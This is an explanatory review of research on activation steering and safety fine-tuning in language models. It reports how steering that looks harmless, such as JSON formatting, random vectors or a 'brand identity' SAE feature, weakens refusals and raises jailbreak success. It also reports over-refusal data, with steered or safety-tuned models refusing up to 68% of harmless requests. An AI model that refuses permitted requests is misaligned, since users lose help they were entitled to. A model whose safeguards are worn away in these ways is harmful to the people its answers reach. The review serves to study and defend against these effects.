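The models were Google's Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The 67 behaviours range from showing empathy and using analogies to making small code changes and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They added this direction to the residual stream at a single middle layer. If steering a behaviour didn't change its own score as intended, they stopped steering it but kept measuring it. This left 52 steerable behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

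The results form a table called the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To fill in a row, the researchers first found the widest range of steering strengths that left the text intact. No sampled answer could be heavily repetitive or have its perplexity under the unsteered model rise by more than 20%. They then picked five evenly spaced strengths within that range, from negative to positive, and generated four answers to each prompt at each strength.

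They used 96 prompts, 16 from each of six sets: ambiguous requests (such as "Book me a flight"), coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. They needed this variety because a behaviour can change only where it could appear, and fixing a bug, for instance, hardly calls for empathy. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

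For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the score as the strength increased. They averaged the 96 slopes and multiplied by w, the width of the strength range:

Δ = w × (1/96) Σ slope_p

If a score rises by an average of 5 points per unit of strength, and strength ranges from −0.02 to 0.02, then Δ is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points.

The researchers tested 3,432 matrix entries in each Gemma model. A 5% threshold applied to each entry separately would have flagged about 170 of them even if steering had no side effects. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the entries it flags.

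After this correction, 33% of the pairs were significantly coupled in Gemma 3 4B, 49% in Gemma 3 12B and 50% in Qwen. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In the two larger models, more than a fifth of the significant effects exceeded half a point. The table shows some of the largest effects in Gemma 3 4B.

| Steered behaviour | Behaviour that changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
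| Explaining policies clearly | Taking initiative | +1.09 |
| Working towards a resolution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security defences to code | Taking initiative | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchiness of advertising copy | −0.89 |

These are changes and not necessarily damage. A user might welcome more examples, or might have asked for a short answer.

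The scores are more reliable for comparing models' answers than for measuring what a person would notice. A second judge, from the Qwen family, ranked a subset of the answers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one researcher rated answers for 15 of the main behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the correlation between their ratings and the judge's reached the preset standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

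### One pattern behind most of the changes

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. It is a scale that runs from terse answers that do only what the user asked to answers with more examples, explanation and unrequested suggestions. Steering many different behaviours moves a model along this scale, so steering for clearer policy explanations also makes the assistant chattier.

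Ong and colleagues estimated how many patterns of similar importance the matrix contains by calculating

(Σ σ_k²)² / Σ σ_k⁴

where σ_k is the strength of the k-th independent pattern. Ten equally strong patterns would give 10, and one pattern alone would give 1. After the team put the measured behaviours on a common scale, the answer was between 4.6 and 4.9. Shuffled versions of the matrices gave 23 to 26.

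The pattern probably doesn't come from the judge. In answers from unsteered models, the strongest pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variance in scores, so the judge doesn't simply give these behaviours similar marks. Changes in answer length also explained little, at most 19% of the variance in the matrix.

The pattern dominates partly because the largest side effects follow it. After the researchers subtracted it, roughly half of the significant effects kept most of their size, and at least 80% kept their sign. In the Gemma models, most of the effects on safety behaviours lay outside this pattern, so checking a steered model for increased wordiness would be a poor test of whether it has become less safe.

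### Side effects that run in opposite directions

In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer includes caveats, while one that focuses on caveats covers less of the subject. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign, as these did. A retest that required both effects to be significant in their observed directions confirmed all 39 such pairs in the smaller Gemma, 89 of the 90 that could be retested in the larger one and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

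Because of reversals like these, no symmetric measure of similarity between two steering directions can perfectly predict side effects. For example, the cosine between the thoroughness and uncertainty directions is the same in either order, so a score based on it must predict the same effect on uncertainty from steering thoroughness as on thoroughness from steering uncertainty.

A small example shows how the reversal can arise. Suppose the steering directions for behaviours A and B are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. Suppose also that later layers detect B along v_B, but detect A along (0.6, −0.8) rather than v_A. Adding each steering direction at strength 1 then changes the two readings as follows.

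| Steered behaviour | Change in reading of A | Change in reading of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| B | −0.28 | +1.00 |

Each direction steers its intended behaviour, but steering A also strengthens B, while steering B weakens A. The change in each reading still follows the opening section's rule, a(r·u). The cosine between the two steering directions doesn't predict these side effects, because the direction that produces a behaviour may differ from the one used to detect it.

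Asymmetry explains only part of why cosine predicts side effects poorly. A symmetric score must get one of the two signs wrong in every reversed pair, so it is wrong for at least 9 to 13% of the effects among mutually significant pairs, but it could still be right for the rest. Cosine did far worse than this when Ong and colleagues used it to predict the effects of held-out behaviours, explaining between 1 and 19% of the variance. The best of several refined versions reached 23%, and which version worked best depended on the model. These results fit Raj's finding that cosines barely predict the size of a side effect.

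### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues built a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the measured behaviour differently. It needs no steered text. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model and recorded its activations at the layer where they would steer and at another layer four or five further on. They then fitted two things to these recordings:

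- a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one
- a probe r_j for each behaviour j, which predicts the judge's score from the later activation

If v_i is the steering direction for behaviour i, the predicted effect on behaviour j is

M̂_ij = r_j · (W v_i)

W estimates what the added vector becomes by the later layer, and the probe estimates how much that will change behaviour j. Swapping i and j changes the calculation, so the predicted effect of steering i on j can have the opposite sign to the predicted effect of steering j on i.

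To test it, the team predicted the effects of steering one behaviour at a time, without using any measured effects from that behaviour's row of the matrix. They scored only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably in ordinary text. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Because the measurements contain noise, the team estimated the highest achievable correlation at 0.83 or above, rather than 1.

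Among the 10% of side effects that the forecast predicted to be largest, it got the direction of change right 68% of the time in Gemma 3 4B, 78% in Gemma 3 12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58% of the time. Cosine did nearly as well on its own top 10%, at 66%, 75% and 67%, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking a behaviour's whole set of side effects, and it also covers behaviours that nobody has managed to steer. The researchers think its errors come mainly from the probes, because replacing the predicted activation shift with the real one improved the results only modestly.

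The forecast also misses most of the largest effects. The tenth it flagged included only 18 to 23% of the effects that were really in the top tenth, although it gave the right direction for at least 90% of those. A cruder method, listing the behaviours that had changed most when the researchers steered other things, found more of the large effects. This works because some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering. Which behaviour was measured alone explained 34 to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, while which behaviour was steered explained 5 to 15%. A developer could therefore test the same sensitive behaviours after every edit and use the forecast to guess which way each will move. However, finding the sensitive behaviours requires building at least part of a cross-effect matrix, and a full one took about 128,000 answers per model.

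### Side effects across safety topics

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested how steering one safety-related behaviour affects others. They used 17 datasets on seven topics: harmful content, bias, hallucination, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattering users or prolonging conversations. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, aiming to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or increase compliance with harmful requests.

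They summarise side effects as "entanglement", the typical change on the datasets outside the target:

E = √[(1/N) Σ (score after − score before)²]

where N is the number of those datasets. Squaring the changes stops gains from cancelling losses. It also means that E can't distinguish improvement from damage, and for one dataset, on political opinions, neither direction counts as better.

Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever behaviour the team steered. Entanglement for the worst-affected topic exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models. For reasoning, it stayed below 2% in all three models. Testing only reasoning, as many steering papers do, would have missed the larger changes. The worst single result was a 76% deterioration in a social behaviour.

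Making models comply with harmful requests also made them flatter users more and try harder to keep users talking. Llama's moral judgement also got much worse and it agreed with toxic statements much more, but Qwen barely changed on either measure, so making a model refuse less doesn't necessarily cause these two changes.

Steering against hallucination had less predictable effects. It moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In one test, Siu and colleagues steered Llama against a form of hallucination in which the model contradicts the text it has been given. They used conditional steering, which applies the edit only to some inputs to limit side effects, but Llama still became more compliant with harmful requests, more biased and less moral.

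Some methods produced far more of the intended effect than others for the same entanglement. When the target was harmful compliance, the ratio of target effect to entanglement was 4.5 to 9.4 for directional ablation and its mean-corrected version, but at most 0.9 for the three methods that add a vector. This fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that ablating the refusal direction disturbed harmless text less than subtracting it did. Ablation did not have this advantage when the target was hallucination, where its ratios were mostly below 1 and the best ratio for any method was 1.7. These ratios also depend on steering strength.

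### Harmless steering and harmful requests

Someone who removes refusals should expect a less safe model. The greater worry is that developers may weaken refusals while working on something else.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two steering directions that a developer might plausibly use. One made models more compliant, and came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a reply opening that refused and one that agreed. The other made models write in JSON, a structured format that software can read, and came from comparing prompts that asked for JSON with prompts that didn't. Both directions improved the models' performance on harmless tasks.

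| Model | Refusals of harmless requests | Answers in valid JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% → 6% | 61% → 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 0% | 63% → 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% → 1% | 69% → 81% |

The team then gave the models 400 harmful requests, first as written and then reworded by automated jailbreak programs, which keep changing a request until the model answers it. These programs had access only to the model's answers and could not control the steering. Both edits made the models easier to jailbreak, and in some cases the attacks succeeded almost 99% of the time.

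The compliance result is not very surprising, since that edit is meant to reduce refusals and a model may refuse harmless and harmful requests in much the same way. The benefit could still be tiny by comparison, because Llama 3 refused only 2 of 100 harmless requests to begin with. The JSON result is more troubling because formatting has no obvious connection with safety. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the answer, where it made refusals less likely. Starting with a curly bracket prevents the model from opening with an apology, and a model that has started to answer tends to continue.

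*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, by a team at the Technical University of Munich, examines steering vectors for traits such as openness, flattery and self-awareness. The team tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests, alone and with two simple jailbreak templates. Without a template, steering typically changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points, although steering Qwen 2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised it from 4% to 42%. With the templates, the changes often exceeded 30 points and ranged from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise.

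A fall in jailbreak success isn't necessarily an improvement. Steering Qwen models towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made jailbreaks succeed less often, but it also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. The models had become more likely to refuse in general, an unintended effect of the steering.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random steering vectors to models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families and gave them 100 harmful requests. In the first version of the paper, this raised compliance from 0% to between 2 and 27%, depending on the model and the request. The later conference version gives a range of 1 to 13%.

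They also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 SAE features. In the first version of the paper, these features produced 2 to 4 points more compliance than random vectors did under identical conditions, but the conference version describes the two as comparable. The figures that follow come from the first version, so they may be too high. Of the 1,000 features, 668 made the model comply with at least five of the 100 requests. The most damaging feature made it comply with 49, but it represented brand identity, which a reviewer reading a list of feature labels would be unlikely to flag as dangerous.

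### Why random directions mattered in one study and not the other

In the control mentioned in the opening section, Ong and colleagues found that random directions moved behaviour scores by only about 0.007 points. The experiments differed in almost every relevant respect, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Ong and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal steering strength, relative to the length of a typical activation | Up to 0.1 in Gemma and 0.8 in Qwen | 0.75 to 2 |
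| Prompts | 96, of which 16 were borderline-harmful | 100 harmful requests |
| Measure | Average change in a behaviour's score | Share of answers that were harmful |

Strength is probably the most important difference. Ong and colleagues applied their random directions at 7.5 times the normal strength, probably in Gemma 3 4B, since they used two judges for this control and did so mainly for that model. The most common strength for that model was 0.02 of a typical activation's length, so 7.5 times that is only 0.15. Korznikov and colleagues used vectors 1.5 times as long as a typical activation in Qwen 2.5 7B and twice as long in Llama 3 8B. The same relative length may disturb one model more than another, but their vectors were about ten times as long in relative terms.

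The measures would also have produced different results at equal strength. A model that refuses every harmful request can only become more compliant, so any disturbance that affects its decisions will raise the compliance rate. A slope fitted across steering strengths can miss the same disturbance. Suppose pushing a model either way along a random direction weakens refusal, so its refusal score is 3, 3.5, 4, 3.5 and 3 at the five strengths from most negative to most positive. The best straight line is flat, so the measured effect is zero. The 0.007 figure presumably comes from a fit like this, since it is in the same units as the rest of the matrix.

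Averaging over all the prompts shrinks the effect further. If 10% of the answers to borderline requests fell from a refusal score of 4 to a score of 1, the average for those 16 prompts would drop by 0.3. The average across all 96 prompts would drop by 0.05, less than the 0.10 the study could reliably detect. The borderline prompts were also much milder than the requests in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Many were harmless questions that sound dangerous.

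The control also uses only six measurements with one sampling seed, and it doesn't show that random steering is safe at the higher strengths that Luo, Feng and colleagues often needed. Korznikov and colleagues tried the brand-identity feature through Goodfire's public steering service at its default settings, and Llama complied with harmful requests there too.

Incoherent text can't explain the higher compliance in *The Rogue Scalpel* either, because the judge had instructions to count incoherent answers as safe. That rule makes the reported compliance rates conservative at the highest steering strengths, where the text starts to become incoherent.

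### The dispute over overlap with refusal

The Munich team attributes the loss of safety to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. If so, a vector should weaken refusal when it points partly against that direction and strengthen refusal when it points partly along it. The team measured each vector's cosine with the refusal direction, then measured how the success of one jailbreak template changed with steering strength. In five of the six models, the two measures had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95, so vectors that pointed more strongly along the refusal direction did more to reduce successful jailbreaks. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, the correlation was 0.15 and not significant.

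Ong and colleagues found no evidence that overlap strengthened refusal. If it did, directions with a higher cosine should have raised the refusal score more. Across about 50 steered behaviours per model, the correlations were instead negative, at −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. The confidence intervals all include zero, and the highest upper limit is 0.19, so the data rule out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one.

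Both teams tested Qwen 2.5 7B, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. In that model, the Munich team found a correlation of −0.92, while Ong and colleagues found −0.11, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.19.

One likely reason is that the teams measured different outcomes. The Munich figures are for harmful requests inside a jailbreak template, and the team presented its results for this template because the effect was clearest there. Ong and colleagues scored how often a model declined, redirected or heavily qualified its answers to mostly innocuous prompts, and they note that they did not test resistance to jailbreaks. A small push against refusal might matter only when a prompt has already brought the model close to complying.

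The refusal directions differed as well. The Munich team derived theirs by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions, as Arditi and colleagues had done. Ong and colleagues appear to have used their own steering direction for strict refusal, derived from prompts that express or suppress it. A direction that reflects whether a request is harmful need not match one that reflects how strictly the model has been told to respond.

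The Munich correlations also come from very few vectors, about nine per model, judging from the published p-values. These vectors fall into two groups, one pointing along the refusal direction and one against it. Two well-separated groups can produce a correlation above 0.9 even if overlap predicts nothing within either group. Ong and colleagues used a larger and more varied set, mostly behaviours unrelated to safety, which is closer to what a developer would steer.

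The Munich team tested its explanation by removing the refusal direction from each steering vector before adding the vector to the model's activations. This reduced the average change in harmful answers by 11 to 25%, depending on the model, whereas it should have restored normal safety if overlap caused the whole effect. In Qwen 2.5 14B, with the template used for the correlations, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. The team suggests that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the component after its removal. Since most of the effect survived, the cosine may mainly indicate which vectors weaken refusal and account for only part of the weakening.

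*The Rogue Scalpel* also suggests other causes. Steering in random directions raised compliance, even though few of those directions can have overlapped much with refusal. An SAE feature that made the model comply with one request was often barely more likely than average to work on another, even in the same category. If steering had weakened refusal in general, it should have affected many requests together.

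A strongly negative cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction is a good reason to test the steered model on harmful requests, but a cosine near zero doesn't justify skipping that test.

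## Adding refusals: feature steering against refusal fine-tuning

Steering a model for a harmless purpose can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. To make it refuse more of them, a developer can strengthen a refusal direction inside the model or fine-tune it on examples of refusals. Both methods can also make the model refuse harmless requests, and both can lower its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

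### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

Microsoft had trained Phi-3 Mini to refuse harmful requests, but the model still answered many that were disguised as role play or research. O'Brien and colleagues tried to fix this by steering a single SAE feature. To choose the feature, they asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 in turn and gave the model 250 test prompts. Feature 22373 produced the most refusals of unsafe prompts.

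Tests for over-refusal use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, the best known, includes questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", alongside some unsafe ones. WildGuard also has both safe and unsafe prompts, but they are longer, and many are elaborate scenarios. OKTest, PHTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject are similar sets. Refusal rates from different sets aren't comparable. For example, before any steering, Phi-3 Mini refused 6% of WildGuard's safe prompts and 22% of XSTest's.

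The table compares clamping the feature to two values with using a system prompt (a standing instruction) that told the model to be responsible and to refuse users who kept insisting.

| Phi-3 Mini | No change | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
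| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |

At the higher setting, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose by 38 points and refusals of safe ones by 62. The gap between the two rates was 52 points without steering, 50 at the lower setting and 28 at the higher one. The gap would have grown if the model had become better at recognising harm, so the feature mostly made the model more likely to refuse any prompt.

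The system prompt hardly affected the benchmarks, but it caused more false refusals on XSTest than either clamp did. It also raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts by only a third as much as the lower clamp did, so the comparison doesn't show what side effects an equally effective prompt would have had. A second internal method, which makes some attention heads give more weight to the safety instruction, allows a closer comparison because the model refused 91.6% of unsafe WildGuard prompts, about the same as with the lower clamp. Benchmark losses were also similar, but the model refused 56% of the safe prompts, compared with 41% with the lower clamp.

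O'Brien and colleagues also tested conversations in which another model leads up to a harmful request over several turns. These attacks succeeded 56% of the time without steering and 33% with the feature set to 12. These figures are weak evidence, because the same system prompt gave an average success rate of 29% in one of the paper's experiments and 71% in another. The researchers attribute such differences to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge.

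### Why refusals don't explain the lost accuracy

O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals to answer exam questions, which would be the simplest explanation for the lower benchmark scores, and found none. The pattern of losses doesn't fit that explanation either. Accuracy fell in all 57 MMLU subjects, by between 5 points (college mathematics) and 54 (high-school world history). Virology lost 14 points and marketing 48, the reverse of what we would expect if the model had been avoiding sensitive topics.

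The steered model also answered C far more often than any other letter, although the correct answers were spread about evenly. This bias could lower the score without any loss of knowledge, since a model that always answered C would get about a quarter of the questions right. But GSM8K has no answer options, and accuracy there fell by more than half, so the model's ability to work through a problem must also have suffered.

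The SAE itself did not cause the losses. When the researchers ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction without steering, MMLU fell by 2 points and the other two scores rose slightly. The losses may not be specific to refusal, either. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a feature for philosophy, accuracy at some settings fell even further than with the refusal feature. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The philosophy results make it unlikely that the losses are simply a consequence of making the model safer. However, the researchers did not test a random direction, so it is unclear how much damage any vector of the same length would have done.

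O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the feature's existing value instead of clamping it. Multiplying by 100 left the benchmarks almost unchanged, but it raised false refusals on XSTest from 22% to 33% without adding any refusals of unsafe prompts. Multiplying by 500 cut MMLU accuracy to 1.8%, which is so far below guessing that most of the answers can't have been valid choices. The feature must have been slightly active on ordinary exam questions, so a large enough multiple seriously disrupted the model's answers.

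### Cheaper ways to steer refusals

Some of the damage came from choosing the most aggressive feature. Another feature, 20528, raised refusals to 79% on unsafe WildGuard prompts and 19% on safe ones, which widened the gap to 60 points. GSM8K fell by 6 points instead of 47, but MMLU still fell by 11.

Weaker steering was enough against one kind of attack, in which an automated search looks for a string of characters that, when added to a request, will make the model start its answer with "Sure". When the researchers clamped both features to 4, the success rate of strings designed for Phi-3 Mini dropped from 54% to 13%. The MMLU score fell by 3 points, with no loss on GSM8K. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these strings work by suppressing refusal features. If so, a modest clamp would directly counteract them. For attacks that reword the request in ordinary language, the success rate fell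 below 10% only on some topics, and only with feature 22373 clamped to 12, the setting that sharply lowered benchmark scores.

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering slightly beyond the safe range greatly reduced math accuracy and added few refusals. As the clamp on one refusal feature rose from 2 to 2.5 to 3, GSM8K accuracy fell from 77% to 61% to 7%, while refusals of unsafe prompts rose only from 77% to 80% to 82%.

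The most effective remedy was to apply the clamp of 12 only to prompts that a separate classifier judged unsafe. Phi-3 Mini then refused 86% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9% of safe ones, and its MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original. These results are probably optimistic, because the classifier came from WildGuard's developers and also served as the judge of refusals. The approach only limits where the damage occurs, so a user whose harmless question is flagged by mistake still gets the damaged model.

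### Refusal fine-tuning and the safety tax

Refusal fine-tuning starts from a list of harmful requests, each paired with a suitable refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce

L = −Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

where x is the request and y_t is the t-th token of the refusal. If the training data contains nothing except refusals, nothing in L penalises the model for getting worse at algebra.

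In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They started with s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had made by training a Qwen model on worked problems. That training had greatly improved its mathematics but also made it answer harmful requests more often. Huang's team then fine-tuned it on 1,000 refusals from one of two datasets, going through the set five times. In the first dataset, every refusal follows the same short piece of reasoning. In the second, called SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before answering.

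| | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they halved the reasoning score and left the model worse than it was before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. Its 10-point drop on the competition is only three of 30 problems, but scores on the other two tests fell as well.

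The difference may have arisen because 1,000 examples of brief, identical reasoning taught the model to stop thinking early on everything. Huang and colleagues didn't test this. Training the model on 1,000 equally short answers to harmless questions, as the equivalent of a random-direction control, would have shown how much of the loss came from learning to refuse. They also didn't measure over-refusal.

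The drop in score depends on the model as well as the data. In a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason, SafeChain lowered the science score by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suspect the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain answers, so the training required little change. SafeChain also reduced harmful answers only from 51% to 42%. In a third model, LIMO, it lowered the science score by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful answers.

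### Training recipes that cost less

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes some loss of general ability from safety fine-tuning as inevitable. Model merging, which combines the weights of two or more versions of a model, was the best remedy in the work it reviews, but it still left a small loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other approaches, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability. That seems to conflict with the results for s1.1-32B, although reasoning can be short without being identical in every example.

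*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. It tests several safety methods, including its own, on a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The last column is an average over two sets of harmful requests, which include jailbreaks.

| Recipe | Safe prompts refused, XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
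| No safety training | 3% | 3% | 8% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 0% | 0% | 6% | 59% |
| R1-Act | 39% | 35% | 73% | 79% |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 24% | 51% | 94% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61% | 44% | 89% | 97% |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 42% | 36% | 65% | 99% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 10% | 18% | 39% | 96% |

SafeChain had the lowest over-refusal, mainly because it barely changed the model. Among the recipes that made the model much safer, over-refusal on XSTest ranged from 10% to 61%. R1-Act was less safe than STAR-1 and also refused more harmless requests, so over-refusal isn't determined by the level of safety alone.

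SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each request, and GPT-4o grades whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the response contains anything harmful, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether it is useful. To reduce over-refusal, Sun and colleagues added harmless requests that look harmful and rewarded the model for recognising them as harmless and answering well. This cut false refusals on XSTest from 42% to 10% and reduced safety by only 3 points.

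To protect reasoning, they mixed in problems from mathematics, coding and other fields, and altered the training steps themselves. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a safety step makes reasoning worse when g_s·g_r is negative. In that case, Sun and colleagues replace g_s with

g_s' = g_s − g_r (g_s·g_r) / ‖g_r‖²

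If g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−2, 3), the corrected gradient is (0, 3). The correction uses the same arithmetic as directional ablation, applied to a training step instead of an activation, and removes only the part of the step that would worsen reasoning. The protection is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only the abilities that the reasoning problems exercise.

On five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, the original 7B model averaged 65.5%. Five other training methods lowered this average by 2 to 6 points, while SAVeR² lowered it by 0.7. At 14 billion parameters, SAVeR² scored slightly higher than the original model, which counts against the idea that some loss is inevitable. The claim that the method eliminates the safety tax is still too strong, because the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The projection itself seems to contribute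 little, since leaving it out lowered the MATH-500 score by 2.5 points and the LiveCodeBench score by 1.2.

The small loss in reasoning and the low over-refusal rate may come from different models. The safety scores published alongside the reasoning results match the version trained without harmless examples, which wrongly refused 42% of XSTest's safe prompts. All these comparisons also come from the team that developed the best-performing method.

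### Steering a model to refuse less

Over-refusal is common enough that researchers have tried to steer it away. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, did this in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and checked for three kinds of specificity:

- general specificity, meaning that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities
- control specificity, meaning that closely related behaviour survives (here, refusing requests that are plainly harmful)
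- robust specificity, meaning that this related behaviour also survives when the inputs change, for instance when someone puts a jailbreak in front of the harmful request

They compared five ways of finding a direction, including a difference of means, a classifier's weights and a vector trained directly to produce the desired answers. For the difference of means, they contrasted helpful answers to harmless requests with refusals of requests that only looked harmful. To keep the model refusing truly harmful requests, they also added refusals of those requests to the side they steered towards. They chose the steering strength at which the model answered the most requests that only looked harmful relative to truly harmful ones.

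The table shows results for the difference of means, before and after steering. In the last two columns, a safety classifier judged the answers.

| Model | PHTest requests answered | MMLU | Safe answers to harmful requests | The same, with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
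| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The five methods mostly preserved general ability. Only the directly trained vector in Qwen caused a statistically significant loss on MMLU or GSM8K, lowering scores by 29 and 17 points respectively. But each test used 500 questions, and Llama's 7-point drop on MMLU wasn't significant, so the tests could have missed moderate damage. The methods also mostly preserved refusal of plainly harmful requests, which fell by at most 10 points.

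Resistance to jailbreaks fell in every model with every method, by between 5 and 30 points. Goyal and Daumé suggest a reason based on a plot of Qwen's activations, where harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak lie close to harmless ones. A jailbreak works by making a request look innocent to the model, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests will affect disguised harmful ones too. The plot shows only two dimensions of the activations, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

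Including refusals in the steering data didn't solve the problem, because the harmful requests being refused were not disguised. Steering without the refusals gave similar results, which is consistent with what Xiong and colleagues found for their compliance vector.

The same weakness appeared when Goyal and Daumé steered models to trust a supplied text over their own memory. The models still answered well from memory when given no text, but accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points when the text was related to the question yet irrelevant. The study has no fine-tuned model for comparison, and fine-tuning a model to refuse less might weaken its resistance to jailbreaks just as much.

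### Training a model to tolerate steering

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, combined the two approaches. Their method, KL-then-steer, first fine-tunes a model so that steering doesn't disturb its ordinary answers, and only then steers it. The training takes ordinary questions x and random steering vectors v, and reduces the average of

KL(trained model steered with v on x ‖ original model on x)

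The vectors contrast unpleasant concepts such as crime or anger with neutral ones such as tennis or science. Their strength and sign vary at random, and some batches have no steering so that the model also works normally without it.

This training doesn't cancel the steering altogether, apparently because it uses only ordinary questions. Jailbreak prompts look very different, so the model hasn't learned to ignore the vector when processing them.

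They tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat, using a difference of means between harmless and harmful replies. They attacked the model with ten known jailbreak templates and with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it. They measured general answer quality with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. In the table, the templates column counts only the most harmful answers.

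| Llama 2 7B Chat | Templates succeed | Prefilling succeeds | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Steering, moderate | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Steering, strong | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer, moderate | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer, strong | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Fine-tuning | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| Cautious system prompt | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |

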